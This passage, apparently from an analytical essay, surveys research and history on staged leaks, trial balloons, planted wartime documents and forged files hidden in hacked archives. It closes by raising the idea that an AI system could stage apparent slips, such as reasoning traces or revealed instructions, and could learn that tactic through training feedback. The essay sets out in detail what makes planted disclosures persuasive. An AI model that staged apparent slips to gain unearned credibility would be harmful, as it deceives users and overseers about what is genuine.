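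A leak lowered trust in the minister by about 1.0 point among people who intended to vote for the minister's own Centre Party, compared with 0.65 among everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance. These supporters' trust also fell by about 0.6 points after a freedom of information request, while other people's stayed roughly the same. Only 66 per cent of all respondents could correctly say afterwards how the information had come out, so the effect on people who took in that detail may be larger than the averages suggest.

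Sorensen's finding and the Swiss one are compatible because they concern trust in different things. Sorensen asked whether people found the leaked material credible. The Swiss respondents rated the politician the documents were about, and nobody asked them whether they believed the documents. A reader may be convinced that industry lobbyists helped write the bill because she saw it in a leaked file, and that belief may lower her trust in the minister.

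Staging a leak about a rival therefore makes people more likely to believe the content and also damages the rival. If the leak is about the stager's own organisation, the gain in belief may come with a loss of trust, because the organisation looks secretive or careless. In the headphones example, the shopper might believe the return rate but trust the retailer a little less because its staff sent a message to the wrong person.

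Not every study found this damage. In *Leaking Trust*, Sparks and Hutchens tested news coverage of a leak from the US Supreme Court, using either a liberal or a conservative argument. Exposure had no direct effect on trust in the court or in the coverage. People's responses depended on their ideology and on how fair they thought the judicial process was. The court was familiar and divisive, while the Swiss minister was fictional, so the Americans had much more than the leak to base an opinion on.

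### Speaking freely when others can leak

The fact that a conversation was leaked should add little to its credibility if the people in it were already allowing for the chance of a leak. *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020) offers some evidence on how well people allow for that chance.

The experiment had 270 people play a committee game for money, 90 under each of three sets of rules. In each round, three experts advised two decision-makers on a project, which went ahead only if both decision-makers approved it. The project would either harm everybody or do good overall while benefiting one decision-maker's group and harming the other's. Each expert had a 50 per cent chance of learning which kind of project it was, and could tell the other experts or keep quiet, but could not lie. The experts then voted on a recommendation. Their discussion was secret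 under one set of rules and public under another. Under the third it was officially secret, but any expert could leak to the decision-makers at a cost of 2 points (40 euro cents) to herself and 1 point to each of the other experts.

Suppose an expert learns that the project is good for her group. If leaks are possible, she should say nothing, because telling the committee would also inform the expert from the group that stands to lose. He could leak the news to his own group's decision-maker, who would then block the project. In theory, fully strategic players would anticipate this, so experts would keep such news to themselves and no leaks would occur.

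In the laboratory, somebody leaked in almost half of the rounds. Experts were more careful when leaks were possible, sharing news of beneficial projects 53 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent under real secrecy. But they still shared more often than was in their interest. When an expert's group stood to benefit, keeping quiet would have raised the project's chance of approval by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the payoffs. Under real secrecy, 87 per cent of decisions about whether to share were the best response to how others actually behaved, compared with 61 per cent when discussion was public and 46 per cent when leaks were possible.

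Practice helped somewhat, as the share of experts who revealed good news about their own group's project fell by 16 points between the first five rounds and the last five with the same payoffs. Experts on the losing side leaked in only about 60 per cent of the cases where it would have helped them. Fehrler and Hahn's *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?* mentions that the *Journal of Politics* successfully replicated the analysis. This replication checked the calculations using the existing data and did not involve a second experiment.

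Fehrler and Hahn found that people go on saying revealing things in private even when they know that a colleague could pass them on. Their experiment didn't test whether people believe leaks too readily, because the experts in this game couldn't lie. Every leak was therefore true, and the decision-makers had no reason to doubt it.

### How large is the bonus, and who shows it?

Nobody seems to have measured the credibility bonus in adults as a difference in stated probability. Nor does anyone seem to have published a replication of Walster and Festinger's experiment, or of the three on secret documents, since 2015. The true bonus in any given setting could be far below the invented figures used earlier, or negative.

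Adults gave more credence to speakers who seemed unaware of them and to documents that had supposedly been secret, and probably to leaked emails. The evidence for the direction of this effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. The effect seems most likely when listeners have some reason to suspect an open message and no strong objection to its conclusion. Young children listening to a friendly researcher showed no such effect, and on one measure showed the opposite. None of these experiments involved an AI source.

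An experiment to measure the size of the bonus would not be hard to run, but it would have to be fairly large. One group would read an open statement and the other an apparent slip with the same wording. If people's stated probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point bonus. They would need about 1,100 in each to detect a three-point bonus, which is what remained in the earlier worked example when half of all slips were staged.

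## How governments use planted leaks and trial balloons

American officials were leaking to newspapers even before the federal government moved to Washington in 1800. Kielbowicz (2006) explains in *The Role of News Leaks in Governance* that "leak" originally meant an accidental slip and only later came to mean a deliberate release to reporters by a source who stays anonymous. The word still suggests an accident, which is useful to officials who release information on purpose.

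*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) cites a mid-1980s survey by Harvard's Kennedy School, in which 42 per cent of the current and former senior US government officials who responded said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. The survey's designers suspected that the true figure was higher, but only half of the people they approached replied, so it could also be lower. According to Kielbowicz, 73 per cent gave drawing attention to an issue as a reason for leaking, and 32 per cent gave sending a message to another branch of government. These are presumably percentages of those who had leaked, not of everyone who responded.

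In 1984, Stephen Hess sorted leaks into six types by motive, and many later writers have used his categories. An ego leak makes the leaker feel important, and a goodwill leak earns credit with a reporter. A policy leak is meant to help or harm a plan. An animus leak settles a grudge, as when Nancy Reagan gave a friendly columnist a story blaming the White House chief of staff for failing to protect her husband in a scandal over arms sales to Iran. A whistle-blower leak exposes something the leaker considers an abuse, and Hess thought it was the only type that usually came from career staff. The sixth type is the trial balloon. Hess guessed that ego was the most common motive, though policy plays a larger role in former officials' accounts.

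Pozen points out that Hess left out accidental leaks. All six of Hess's types are deliberate on the leaker's part, so the share of leaks that are staged depends heavily on whose intention counts. Nearly every leak is staged if the leaker's intention is enough, and fewer are if only the intention of the leaker's superiors counts, though nobody seems to have measured that lower share. Both authorized and unauthorized leaks matter to readers, because an official who leaks without permission may be just as keen to persuade them as one who has it.

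### Plants, pleaks and true leaks

Pozen places disclosures on a scale from plants to true leaks, according to how far the president has openly or tacitly approved them. Most anonymous disclosures are pleaks, which fall somewhere between the two. For example, a department might let an official talk to a reporter about a subject without checking what he says. Some superiors make disclosures possible but are careful never to instruct anyone to make them.

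Where a disclosure falls on the scale depends on how close the official is to the president, how much the president would want the information out, and how likely he would be to approve of this official releasing it in this way. The disclosures by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who passed many secret files to outsiders, score close to zero on all three. A Secretary of State who briefs a newspaper against a rival department is harder to place, because she has considerable authority over what to reveal about foreign policy but the president may not have wanted that story told. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, once said that "someone at my level never leaks". Pozen takes this to mean that disclosures by someone so close to the president were in effect the president's own.

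Reporters often can't tell the difference either. Leading national security journalists told Pozen that they frequently don't know how much authorisation a source has and could not realistically find out. A single story can also combine several kinds of disclosure. A reporter may pick up one fact from a true leak and tell the White House that a story is coming, and officials then supply more facts to shape it. If experienced reporters who know their source can't classify a disclosure, readers have little chance of estimating what share of leaks is staged.

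### Do unpunished leaks keep plants believable?

Leaking classified information to the press is nearly always a crime in the United States, but prosecutors have rarely brought charges. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases between the Espionage Act of 1917 and late 2013, eight of them under President Obama. Even among leaks that intelligence agencies reported to the Justice Department or that officials documented publicly, fewer than 3 in 1,000 led to an indictment.

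The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial would expose more secrets. Pozen accepts this as part of the reason but doubts that it is enough. Between 2005 and 2009, the FBI opened 26 investigations into leaks that intelligence agencies had referred, and identified suspects in 14. The Justice Department also made its own work harder by restricting when prosecutors could demand evidence from journalists, who usually know who the leaker is.

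He argues that presidents and their senior officials also gain from tolerating leaks, partly because "plants need to be watered with leaks". Suppose the government prosecuted a dozen leakers every year. Fewer people would risk leaking without permission, and those who did would often face a visible investigation. Observers would then conclude that most stories that weren't followed by an investigation came from the White House, and reporters who printed them would look like the president's messengers. By leaving most unauthorized leaks unpunished, the government makes its own plants hard to identify.

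Pozen's main example is the 2012 news coverage of CIA drone strikes in Yemen. The stories relied on unnamed American officials, and several reported that the Yemeni government had consented to the strikes. He assumes for the sake of argument that the White House had approved these disclosures. If so, Americans learned that the programme existed and that it seemed to respect Yemen's sovereignty, without either government having to acknowledge it officially. The stories would have been little different from a press release if everybody had known that the White House was behind them, but outsiders could not be sure because so many people in Washington leak.

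The staged-share formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials plant 30 stories a year and another 70 are true leaks. If a crackdown stops 60 of the true leaks, the staged share rises from 30 to 75 per cent, even though officials plant no more stories. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a reader's belief after an apparent leak falls from 0.72 to 0.56. An open statement would produce a belief of 0.60, so planting a story would now persuade the reader less than saying the same thing openly.

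Pozen does not claim that anyone designed the system this way. He cannot rule out that the leakier parts of government gained power over time and their practices spread.

In *Creaky Leviathan*, a reply to Pozen, Sagar accepts that the government benefits from plants and pleaks but doubts that it tolerates true leaks by choice. He suggests that it lacks the means to stop them. If prosecutors routinely forced American journalists to reveal their sources, leakers would turn to publishers abroad. Lie detectors are unreliable, and the press and civil liberties groups attack any president who tries to enforce the law. Sagar compares the Justice Department to a guard dog that has stopped biting trespassers because its owner kicks it when it does. President Reagan, for example, tried to introduce lie-detector tests and rules on talking to the press, but journalists protested, his Secretary of State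 rebelled, and the crackdown lasted three weeks.

Sagar also doubts that genuine leaks hide planted ones very well, since a careful observer can ask whom a disclosure serves. For example, Senator John McCain and several journalists argued that the drone stories had come from the White House, because they made the president look tough before an election.

Asking that question will expose a crude plant, but a more skilful leaker can exploit it. Kielbowicz describes how the US Army once leaked an Air Force staff paper that disparaged the Navy's newest aircraft carriers. Anyone who asked whom the leak served would probably have named the Air Force, but the Army gained by setting its two rivals against each other. Suspicion can also cause false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested that the United States should remove its missiles from Turkey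 if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. The idea was Lippmann's own, but his column had often carried leaks from the administration, so Moscow took it for a White House offer. Sagar himself says that ordinary citizens may lack the time or interest to work out where a leak came from. A plant meant for them can therefore succeed even if foreign intelligence services see through it.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

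The low number of prosecutions can't settle the dispute, because either explanation would account for it. A better test is whether prosecutions increase when an obstacle is removed. In 1980, Congress passed a law, specifically with leak cases in mind, that lets courts handle classified evidence without making it public. Prosecutions did not noticeably increase. This is evidence against the view that the risk of exposing secrets at trial was holding prosecutors back, but it doesn't bear on the political obstacles Sagar describes.

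Pozen also predicts that prosecutions will stay rare even as technology makes leakers easier to catch. A steep and lasting rise would suggest that prosecutions had been rare mainly because leakers were hard to catch. The eight cases under Obama are slight evidence for that explanation, although eight is a tiny number if classified leaks happen almost daily, as government studies have suggested.

An agency that wanted to stop leaks but feared a public trial could reprimand or dismiss the leaker instead. Pozen requested records of such penalties going back to 1970, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found none for a suspected media leaker. The searches may have missed some, and Sagar notes that campaigners can turn disciplinary cases into public fights too. Still, it seems unlikely that these agencies were trying very hard to stop leaks.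 The lack of records doesn't show that they wanted to protect planted stories in particular. Quiet reprimands wouldn't help outsiders tell which of the remaining stories were planted, so an agency concerned only with hiding its plants could have issued many of them, as long as they didn't deter too many leakers.

The best evidence about motive would be internal papers in which officials discussed how a crackdown on leaks would affect their own planted ones. The closest thing in Pozen's account is President Clinton's 2000 message vetoing a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information. Clinton warned that the bill might discourage officials from legitimate activities such as press briefings. He evidently wanted officials to be able to talk to reporters, but he didn't mention needing true leaks as cover for planted ones.

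Whether true leaks provide cover for planted ones is a separate question, and easier to test. Researchers could tell some people that the government prosecutes dozens of leakers a year and others that it prosecutes almost none. Both groups would then read the same anonymously sourced story, say who they thought had released it, and estimate how likely it was to be true. If Pozen is right, the first group should suspect a plant more often and believe the story less. He thinks something similar happened under Obama, when critics responded to a handful of prosecutions by treating the administration's anonymous briefings as hypocritical. That is suggestive, but these critics may have distrusted the administration anyway.

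Sagar is probably right that presidents would stop many genuine leaks if they could do so easily. But genuine leaks could still make planted ones harder to recognise, whether or not anyone intended this. Similarly, ordinary software faults could make an AI system's staged slips harder to recognise, even if the developer was doing its best to fix every fault. Audiences might therefore not be sceptical enough of apparent slips.

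### Trial balloons

To float a trial balloon, officials release a proposal unofficially, watch the reaction, and then either adopt the proposal or deny that anyone had decided on it.

Kielbowicz gives an example from 1953. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles talked to reporters about a possible settlement of Korea's boundary, on condition that they present the idea on their own authority and not name him. Members of Congress reacted angrily, and the White House issued a denial, which Dulles himself had drafted, stating that the administration had "never reached any conclusion" that a permanent division of Korea was desirable or feasible.

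The denial was literally true, since discussing an idea is not the same as reaching a conclusion about it, but most people would have taken it to mean that the newspapers had got the story wrong. The reporters knew the story was right and couldn't explain why without breaking their promise to Dulles. He had learned what Congress thought of the idea, and the newspapers had lost some of their credibility.

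Governments use trial balloons partly to learn what people think. The Carter administration floated a boycott of the 1980 Olympics and polled opinion on it at home and abroad. The Ford and Carter administrations leaked possible new petrol taxes, then abandoned them when the public objected.

A trial balloon can also get people used to something the government already intends to do. The Johnson administration used a leak to prepare the public for a troop increase in Vietnam. Officials may leak several options at once, some of them very unpopular, so that a merely unpleasant one is easier to accept.

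Officials may leak a proposal to test reactions before they decide, or to soften reactions to a decision they have already made. To test reactions, they should leak the proposal they are actually considering, because they would learn little from reactions to an exaggerated version. If they have already decided, they may do better to leak something worse so that the real policy seems mild by comparison. Outsiders usually can't tell which they are doing. When the final policy is milder than the leaked one, the government may have listened to objections, or it may have planned the milder policy from the start. Internal drafts from before the leak could show which happened, but they seldom become public until much later.

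President Johnson once used a trial balloon to gain bargaining leverage. He had an aide plant a story that the administration might cut its support for American rice growers, though he had no such plan. The growers and their representatives in Congress came to plead with him, and he offered to drop the imaginary cut in return for their support on other matters. His bluff depended on people believing the story. Most trial balloons depend less on belief, because people's reactions to a proposal can be useful even if they suspect the government is behind it.

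Trial balloons are therefore better evidence that officials value deniability than that they seek a credibility bonus. The same is true of the drone stories, where much of the benefit was that nobody had to admit anything. But Kielbowicz notes that leaked information can persuade people more than a message through formal channels, and that government staff pay more attention to news that seems to have been "pried loose". Although these are observations by people who study government, not measurements, they suggest that some leakers do get a credibility bonus, even from readers who work in government.

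### Careless remarks that helped the speaker

Strategic indiscretion is harder to document than planting, because the speaker has to look careless and will rarely admit afterwards that he wasn't. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first Secretary of State, is a possible example. News stories reported undiplomatic remarks Haig made about world leaders at a staff meeting. The leak looked like an attack on him, but it helped him, because some people had thought he wasn't tough enough for the job and the remarks made him seem confident and independent. Kielbowicz calls the episode a "reverse blame leak". It doesn't show that Haig arranged the leak or chose his words hoping they would get out.

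In another of Kielbowicz's cases, where the intention is clear, a presidential assistant who was competing with a colleague leaked a story that he himself was about to lose his West Wing post. Reporters asked the colleague, who had the most to gain, whether it was true. The colleague was not yet powerful enough to force the assistant out, so he had to deny both the story and any part in leaking it, and the denial strengthened the assistant's position. The assistant was able to hide his role because people don't expect anyone to leak bad news about himself. Anyone who knows that people more readily believe statements against the speaker's own interest can choose a disclosure that looks damaging but does him little harm.

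Open-microphone remarks are the simplest case for judging whether a disclosure was deliberate, because everyone knows who spoke and what he said, and the only doubt is whether he knew the microphone was on. The fact that a remark helped the speaker doesn't show that he planned it, since real blunders sometimes turn out well. Stronger evidence would be a note planning the remark or testimony from someone who helped prepare it, and without such evidence it is only possible to say that the remark was convenient.

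### Public words, private words and actions

Governments also use the press to speak to one another. In 1961, President Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to know that the United States was determined to stay in West Berlin, but he feared that saying so himself would make the crisis worse. He told James Reston of the New York Times that it would be "helpful" if Reston reported this on his own authority. Reston described the conversation in his memoirs, so in this case there is little doubt about what the president intended.

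Kennedy was choosing between channels, and political scientists have long disagreed about which carries the most weight. One influential view is that public threats are more credible than private ones, because backing down in public hurts a leader politically. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested this view on the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, using more than 18,000 declassified American documents.

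State Department papers recorded what Soviet officials said in private, a government service that monitored foreign broadcasts recorded what they said in public, and White House papers recorded how American leaders judged Soviet intentions. The researchers used machine learning to turn these documents into weekly measures of how determined the Soviet Union sounded in public, how determined it sounded in private, and how determined the White House thought it was. They compiled a fourth measure, of costly Soviet actions, by hand from the New York Times.

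Soviet actions affected the White House's judgement far more than Soviet statements, whether public or private. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, the opposite of what the theory of costly public threats predicts. In a short account of the research, Min attributes this to the amount of information officials had to handle. The Soviet Union made so many public statements, for so many audiences, that American officials could not keep up with them and could easily misread them. Private messages were rarer, more precise and meant for a single reader.

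This is useful evidence, from real decisions instead of a laboratory, that people in power give private messages extra weight. However, the study covers only one crisis between two governments, and it measures how far messages influenced the White House, not whether they were true. Other week-to-week changes may have affected both what Soviet diplomats said in private and what the White House believed.

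Min's explanation, unlike the usual one for apparent accidents, doesn't require the speaker to seem unaware of the listener. The Soviet messages were addressed to the Americans, who knew that Moscow was trying to influence them. If the White House gave these messages more weight because they were clear and rare, a staged slip might also gain weight by standing out from a stream of official statements, even if nobody believed it was an accident. An experiment on apparent slips would therefore need a comparison message that is just as short and specific but openly meant for the reader.

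## Planted documents in war and in hacked archives

Armies plant documents as well as stories. The Roman writer Frontinus credited Philip of Macedon with planting a document to pass through the Dardanelles unopposed in about 340 BC. War is useful for studying the tactic because archives often reveal afterwards who staged what, and a general who believes a document usually moves his troops.

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study the CIA sponsored around 1980, condenses this experience into ten maxims. The tenth, on leaking false plans to an enemy, is that people scrutinise apparent windfalls and often disbelieve them, while genuine leaks often happen in ways that seem improbable. If that is right, an intelligence officer can't learn much from how odd a discovery looks, because real accidents can be absurd and a careful planner will avoid absurdity.

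### Ten sets of plans

In *Stratagem* (1969), Barton Whaley studied 114 military operations since 1914 that involved surprise or deception. In ten of them, the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five sets were planted, and the victims believed all five. The attackers had lost the other five by accident, and the victims dismissed four of those.

| | Victim believed the plans | Victim dismissed the plans |
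|---|---|---|
| **False plans, planted** | Gaza (1917), St Mihiel (1918), Alam el Halfa (1942), Sicily (1943), the "Bavarian redoubt" (1945) | None |
| **Genuine plans, lost by accident** | Germany's summer offensive in Russia (1942) | Warsaw (1920), Belgium (1940), France (1940), Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union (1941) |

The victims judged the plans less accurately than a coin toss would have. If belief had nothing to do with whether the plans were genuine, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. But with only ten cases, the result depends heavily on how the historian classified each one. Belgium and France in 1940 appear to be the same captured papers counted twice. The Gaza case, in which a British rider dropped a haversack of false papers, is also disputed. Roads to the Great War (2019), a history blog, reports that most historians think the Turks and Germans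 were deceived, but the writer Brian Garfield argued that they dismissed at least part of the material. If Belgium and France are counted once and Gaza is counted as a failed deception, chance would produce a split at least as uneven about one time in five. Other corrections could make the split more uneven, since according to many accounts Stalin dismissed the 1942 plans that Whaley lists as believed.

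The selection of cases is a bigger problem. A defender who believes a genuine leaked plan can prepare for the attack, so it is no surprise. If the attacker didn't use deception either, the operation falls outside Whaley's 114 cases. His method therefore tends to leave out genuine plans that people believed. It should include failed plants, which still count as deception, but only if somebody recorded them. A defender who throws away a suspicious map may never mention it, and the officer who planted it has little reason to report the failure.

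Whaley put the count in a chapter of "speculative insights" and thought he had missed many of the ruses in his cases. He also finished the book shortly before Britain and the United States began opening their secret files on wartime deception. The count shows that planted plans have sometimes worked and genuine ones have sometimes failed to convince, but it can't show how often either happens. Planting documents was also fairly unusual, since Whaley found fake documents of any kind in eight operations, compared with feints in 49.

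### The plans that fell into Belgium

On 10 January 1940, Major Helmuth Reinberger accepted a lift to Cologne in a light aircraft. He was carrying plans for the German attack in the west, although his orders forbade taking such papers by air. The pilot got lost, mistook the Meuse for the Rhine and came down near Mechelen-sur-Meuse, just inside Belgium. Reinberger tried to burn the papers behind some bushes, reportedly with matches borrowed from a farmer, but Belgian border guards put out the fire. At the guard post he pushed what was left into a stove, and an officer pulled it out again.

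The Belgians put their army on alert and told the French and British what the papers contained. Many Allied officers suspected that the papers had been planted, and their suspicion grew when no attack came in the next few days. The accident was real, and Hitler had postponed the attack, but the suspicion was reasonable because the story sounds like a clumsy invention.

Allied commanders already expected the main attack to come through Belgium, so the content of the papers was not especially hard to believe. People doubted the papers because of how they had arrived, which fits the tenth maxim well. The case is weaker evidence that such doubts do harm, because by May the Germans had moved their main thrust south to the Ardennes, and an officer who had trusted the papers completely would have been watching the wrong place.

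### The map at Alam el Halfa

In August 1942, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel was preparing to attack around the southern end of the British line in Egypt. Desert armies relied on maps that marked where the ground was firm enough for vehicles, so the British staff drew a false one that showed firm ground where tanks would sink into soft sand. Soldiers drove a scout car up to a minefield near the German positions and abandoned it as though a mine had disabled it. They left the map inside, creased and stained with tea, and the Germans took it.

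When Rommel attacked at the end of the month, some of his tanks got stuck in soft sand and wasted fuel. In his memoirs, Francis de Guingand, the British chief of staff, called the ruse a success. But Rommel was already short of fuel, and minefields and air attacks had slowed his advance, so he might have ended up in the same sand even without the map.

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish three aims of a deceiver: first to change what the target believes, then to change what the target does, and finally to benefit from it. They point out that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim. There is fair evidence that the Germans took the map seriously, but much less that it determined where their tanks went.

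### Operation Mincemeat

In 1943 the Allies were about to invade Sicily and wanted the Germans to defend somewhere else. British naval intelligence officers obtained the body of a homeless man, Glyndwr Michael, and gave him the uniform and papers of an invented Major William Martin of the Royal Marines. In a briefcase chained to him, they put a personal letter from one British general to another, which implied that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia. According to the letter, the Allies hoped to make the Germans think the target was Sicily, so any real preparations against Sicily that the Germans noticed would look like part of the deception.

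On 30 April, a British submarine released the body off Huelva in southern Spain, where the Germans had an active agent. A fisherman found it, and the Spanish navy took charge of the briefcase. Spain was officially neutral, so the Germans could not simply demand the letters. The British sent anxious messages asking for the letters back, worded to convince anyone who saw the messages that the letters mattered. Spanish officials eventually extracted the letters without breaking the seals, let the Germans copy them, and returned them. British examiners could tell that somebody had opened them, and in mid-May British codebreakers read a German message warning of landings in Greece. The Germans sent an armoured division from France to Greece, and the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July.

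Mincemeat is the best documented of Whaley's planted plans, but its letter was only one part of a wider deception plan, Barclay. Daniel and colleagues describe how Barclay raised the threat of several other Mediterranean landings and faked two postponements of invasions that nobody intended to carry out. Hitler was also already worried about the Balkans. Whaley estimates that the Germans kept between 13 and 28 divisions there from early 1943 until late 1944 to meet a largely empty threat. The letter probably strengthened German belief in that threat, but it was not the only reason the divisions were there.

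The journalist Ian Colvin, who wrote a book about Operation Mincemeat, assumed the British could never use the trick again. Whaley disagreed, calling Mincemeat a small variation on Meinertzhagen's haversack. He thought an old ruse could keep working as long as the source was credible and the content fitted what the victim already believed. The Germans had picked up the false map in Egypt only eight months before they read Major Martin's letters. People who have fallen for a planted document don't always become suspicious of the next one, perhaps because they never learn that the earlier one was planted.

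### Making the victim work

The victims in these cases had to work to get the information. The Germans had to search a vehicle in a minefield, and later to press Spanish officials for days. Before the battle of St Mihiel in 1918, an American colonel in Belfort wrote a letter about a false offensive, threw the carbon paper into his hotel wastebasket and went out, and the paper was gone when he came back.

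Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, did something similar with an entire newspaper. In June 1941, Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union and wanted everyone to expect an invasion of Britain. Goebbels published a signed article suggesting that within two months Britain would suffer the fate of Crete, which German paratroopers had just captured. As soon as foreign correspondents had copies, officials conspicuously withdrew the edition. Goebbels had published the article openly, so only the withdrawal made it look like an indiscretion. The world's press believed the article, and Goebbels encouraged rumours that he was in disgrace.

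A document that takes effort to obtain could seem more credible because someone who wanted it read would presumably have made it easier to get. A spy who worked to get it may also be reluctant to tell his superiors that it is worthless. Both explanations are plausible, but no army tested them by comparing a letter the enemy had to work for with the same letter handed over freely.

### Why fitting the victim's beliefs helps

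The CIA study's first maxim is that strengthening a belief is easier than changing it. Daniel and colleagues report that this holds even when the target knows deception is possible, because people still favour their initial hypothesis. In the summer of 1940, for example, British intelligence expected a German landing on England's east coast. When reconnaissance aircraft photographed landing craft gathering along the Channel, opposite the south coast, a senior intelligence committee decided they were a decoy.

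A victim doesn't have to be stupid to make this mistake. Suppose that an intelligence staff thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of an attack in the north and a 20 per cent chance of one in the south. The staff also thinks that 30 per cent of captured plans are plants. For simplicity, genuine plans always name the right place and plants always name the wrong one. If the staff captures a plan to attack in the north, the chance that it is a plant is:

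(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.10

If the plan names the south instead, the chance is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The staff has reasoned correctly from its assumptions, but it is six times as suspicious of the plan that contradicts its expectations as of the one that confirms them. A deceiver can write a plan to match those expectations, while an officer who loses a genuine plan has no such choice. This difference could explain much of the pattern in Whaley's count. The staff wrongly assumes that deceivers are equally likely to plant a plan whether or not it matches what the staff expects. If they mostly plant plans that match, the staff should be more suspicious of such plans than this calculation suggests.

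### Watching the reaction

The British could check whether Mincemeat was working by examining the returned letters and reading German messages, so they could have changed the plan if the Germans had dismissed it. At Alam el Halfa they knew only that the map was gone, at least until they could question prisoners. Daniel and colleagues identify feedback as a key element of successful deception, and another of the CIA study's maxims makes the same point. An AI system would also need feedback to learn the tactic through training.

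Feedback can show deceivers that their plan has failed. John Masterman, who chaired the British committee that ran double agents during the Second World War, described an attempt to let the Germans discover that one of these agents was working for Britain. The British hoped the Germans would then form a false idea of how Britain ran such agents, and would trust the others because they behaved differently. The agent's handlers made blatant mistakes on purpose, but the Germans went on treating him as genuine.

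This was a staged slip in the full sense, and it failed because the Germans did not treat it as a slip. They already believed in the agent, and his controllers may not have wanted to admit that they had lost him. An apparent mistake persuades people only if they notice it and draw the intended conclusion, and people overlook mistakes that contradict what they believe.

### Altered documents among genuine ones

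Cold War intelligence services combined planted documents with stolen ones. Ladislav Bittman, the former Czechoslovak officer quoted earlier, estimated in *Active Measures* that there were more than ten thousand disinformation operations in that period. In one, forged Nazi documents lay hidden in a forest lake in Bohemia. Hackers can now obtain thousands of real documents at once and alter only a few. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), an investigation by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, calls the result a tainted leak and shows in detail how somebody made one.

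In October 2016, David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Russian government, received emails that looked like security warnings from Google. He followed a link and typed his password into a fake login page. Fifteen days later, a group calling itself CyberBerkut published some of his documents. Several showed no sign of tampering, but one was a heavily altered report about a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

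Citizen Lab compared the published version with Satter's original, which listed 14 articles, all by Radio Liberty. The altered version listed 24 and no longer made clear that the project belonged to a single broadcaster, so Satter seemed to be paying journalists across the Russian media to attack the government. Most of the added articles were about corruption among people close to President Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russian state media then cited the document as evidence of a CIA plot to start a revolution.

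Almost all the added articles existed. A reporter who looked them up would have found them, with the right authors and subjects, and might have taken this as confirmation. The false claim was that Satter's project had paid for them, which is much harder to check. CyberBerkut had published the report as screenshots, so there was no file data to examine either.

In 2015, the same group had published documents from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. Somebody had added a budget row to make it look as if the foundations were funding Navalny's anti-corruption organisation, but had put a dollar amount in the approval date column. That mistake alone would hardly have proved forgery, since real budgets contain errors too. The proof came when another website, DC Leaks, published unaltered copies of the same documents. Journalists at *Foreign Policy* compared the two versions,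 and Citizen Lab later checked them against the originals.

Another maxim in the CIA study, named after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones, is that deception gets harder as the target gains sources the deceiver doesn't control. DC Leaks was such a source. In Satter's case, the comparison was possible only because he still had the original and agreed to share it. Citizen Lab found strong but circumstantial evidence of Russian government sponsorship, and could not establish who had altered the files.

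### Why genuine surroundings help a forgery

Someone who forges a single document has to convince people that it came from the right office. In a stolen archive, the genuine documents make that origin believable because they share the forgery's names, layout and writing style. The victim can't deny the theft, which is real, and if he says that one document is false, he seems to admit that the rest are true. To prove the alteration he may have to publish a private original, and third parties such as Navalny may have no original to publish.

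Spot checks offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose an archive contains 21,000 emails, 20 of them forged, and a reporter checks 100 chosen at random. There is a 91 per cent chance that all 100 are genuine. She could then correctly conclude that nearly all of the archive is real, but most people will see only the few documents that somebody promotes on social media. If 40 circulate there, including all 20 forgeries, half of what they see is forged. The documents that attract the most attention therefore need checking individually, however reliable the rest of the archive is.

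Most of the messages in a tainted leak were private, and readers are right to think that the people who wrote them did not expect an audience. But the person who altered the documents intended the changes for readers of the leak.

### The Macron campaign's decoys

During the French presidential election of 2017, the victims of a hack may have planted false documents themselves. *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) describes a campaign of rumours and forgeries against Emmanuel Macron, then a hack of his staff's computers, then a leak. On 5 May, two days before the final vote, somebody released 15 gigabytes of data, including 21,075 emails. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in almost half a million tweets within 24 hours, although none of the documents had come from Macron himself.

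According to Citizen Lab, the release appears to have included forgeries that suggested improper conduct. The campaign quickly announced that some of the files were fake, and the French electoral authority asked the media not to pass them on. After the vote, campaign staff claimed that the files probably also contained fakes they had made themselves to waste the intruders' time. Citizen Lab treated this claim as uncertain, and the campaign had an obvious reason to make it even if it was false.

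Decoys could help the victim of a hack in two ways. Thieves who know about the decoys must check what they have stolen before using it, and there was little time for that before this election. Readers who know about them have a reason to doubt any embarrassing document. The second benefit requires only announcing that decoys exist, so a politician whose embarrassing emails are all genuine could get it too.

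Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote, a margin so large that he could have won even if many people had believed the forgeries, so his win is weak evidence that the decoys worked. The staff did not talk about the decoys publicly until after the election, so the decoys can't have influenced how voters judged the files. Jeangène Vilmer attributes the operation's failure to luck and structural features of the French case, as well as to the campaign's preparations and response.

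## How an AI system's output can look like an accidental disclosure

Text from an AI system can look private or unguarded in at least five ways. It can appear as a reasoning trace, a message between agents, revealed hidden instructions, a message sent to the wrong person, or an admission of fault. Unlike the documents in a tainted leak, this text usually comes from the same system as the chatbot's open answers, and one company runs the software that displays both.

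### Text that looks like private thought

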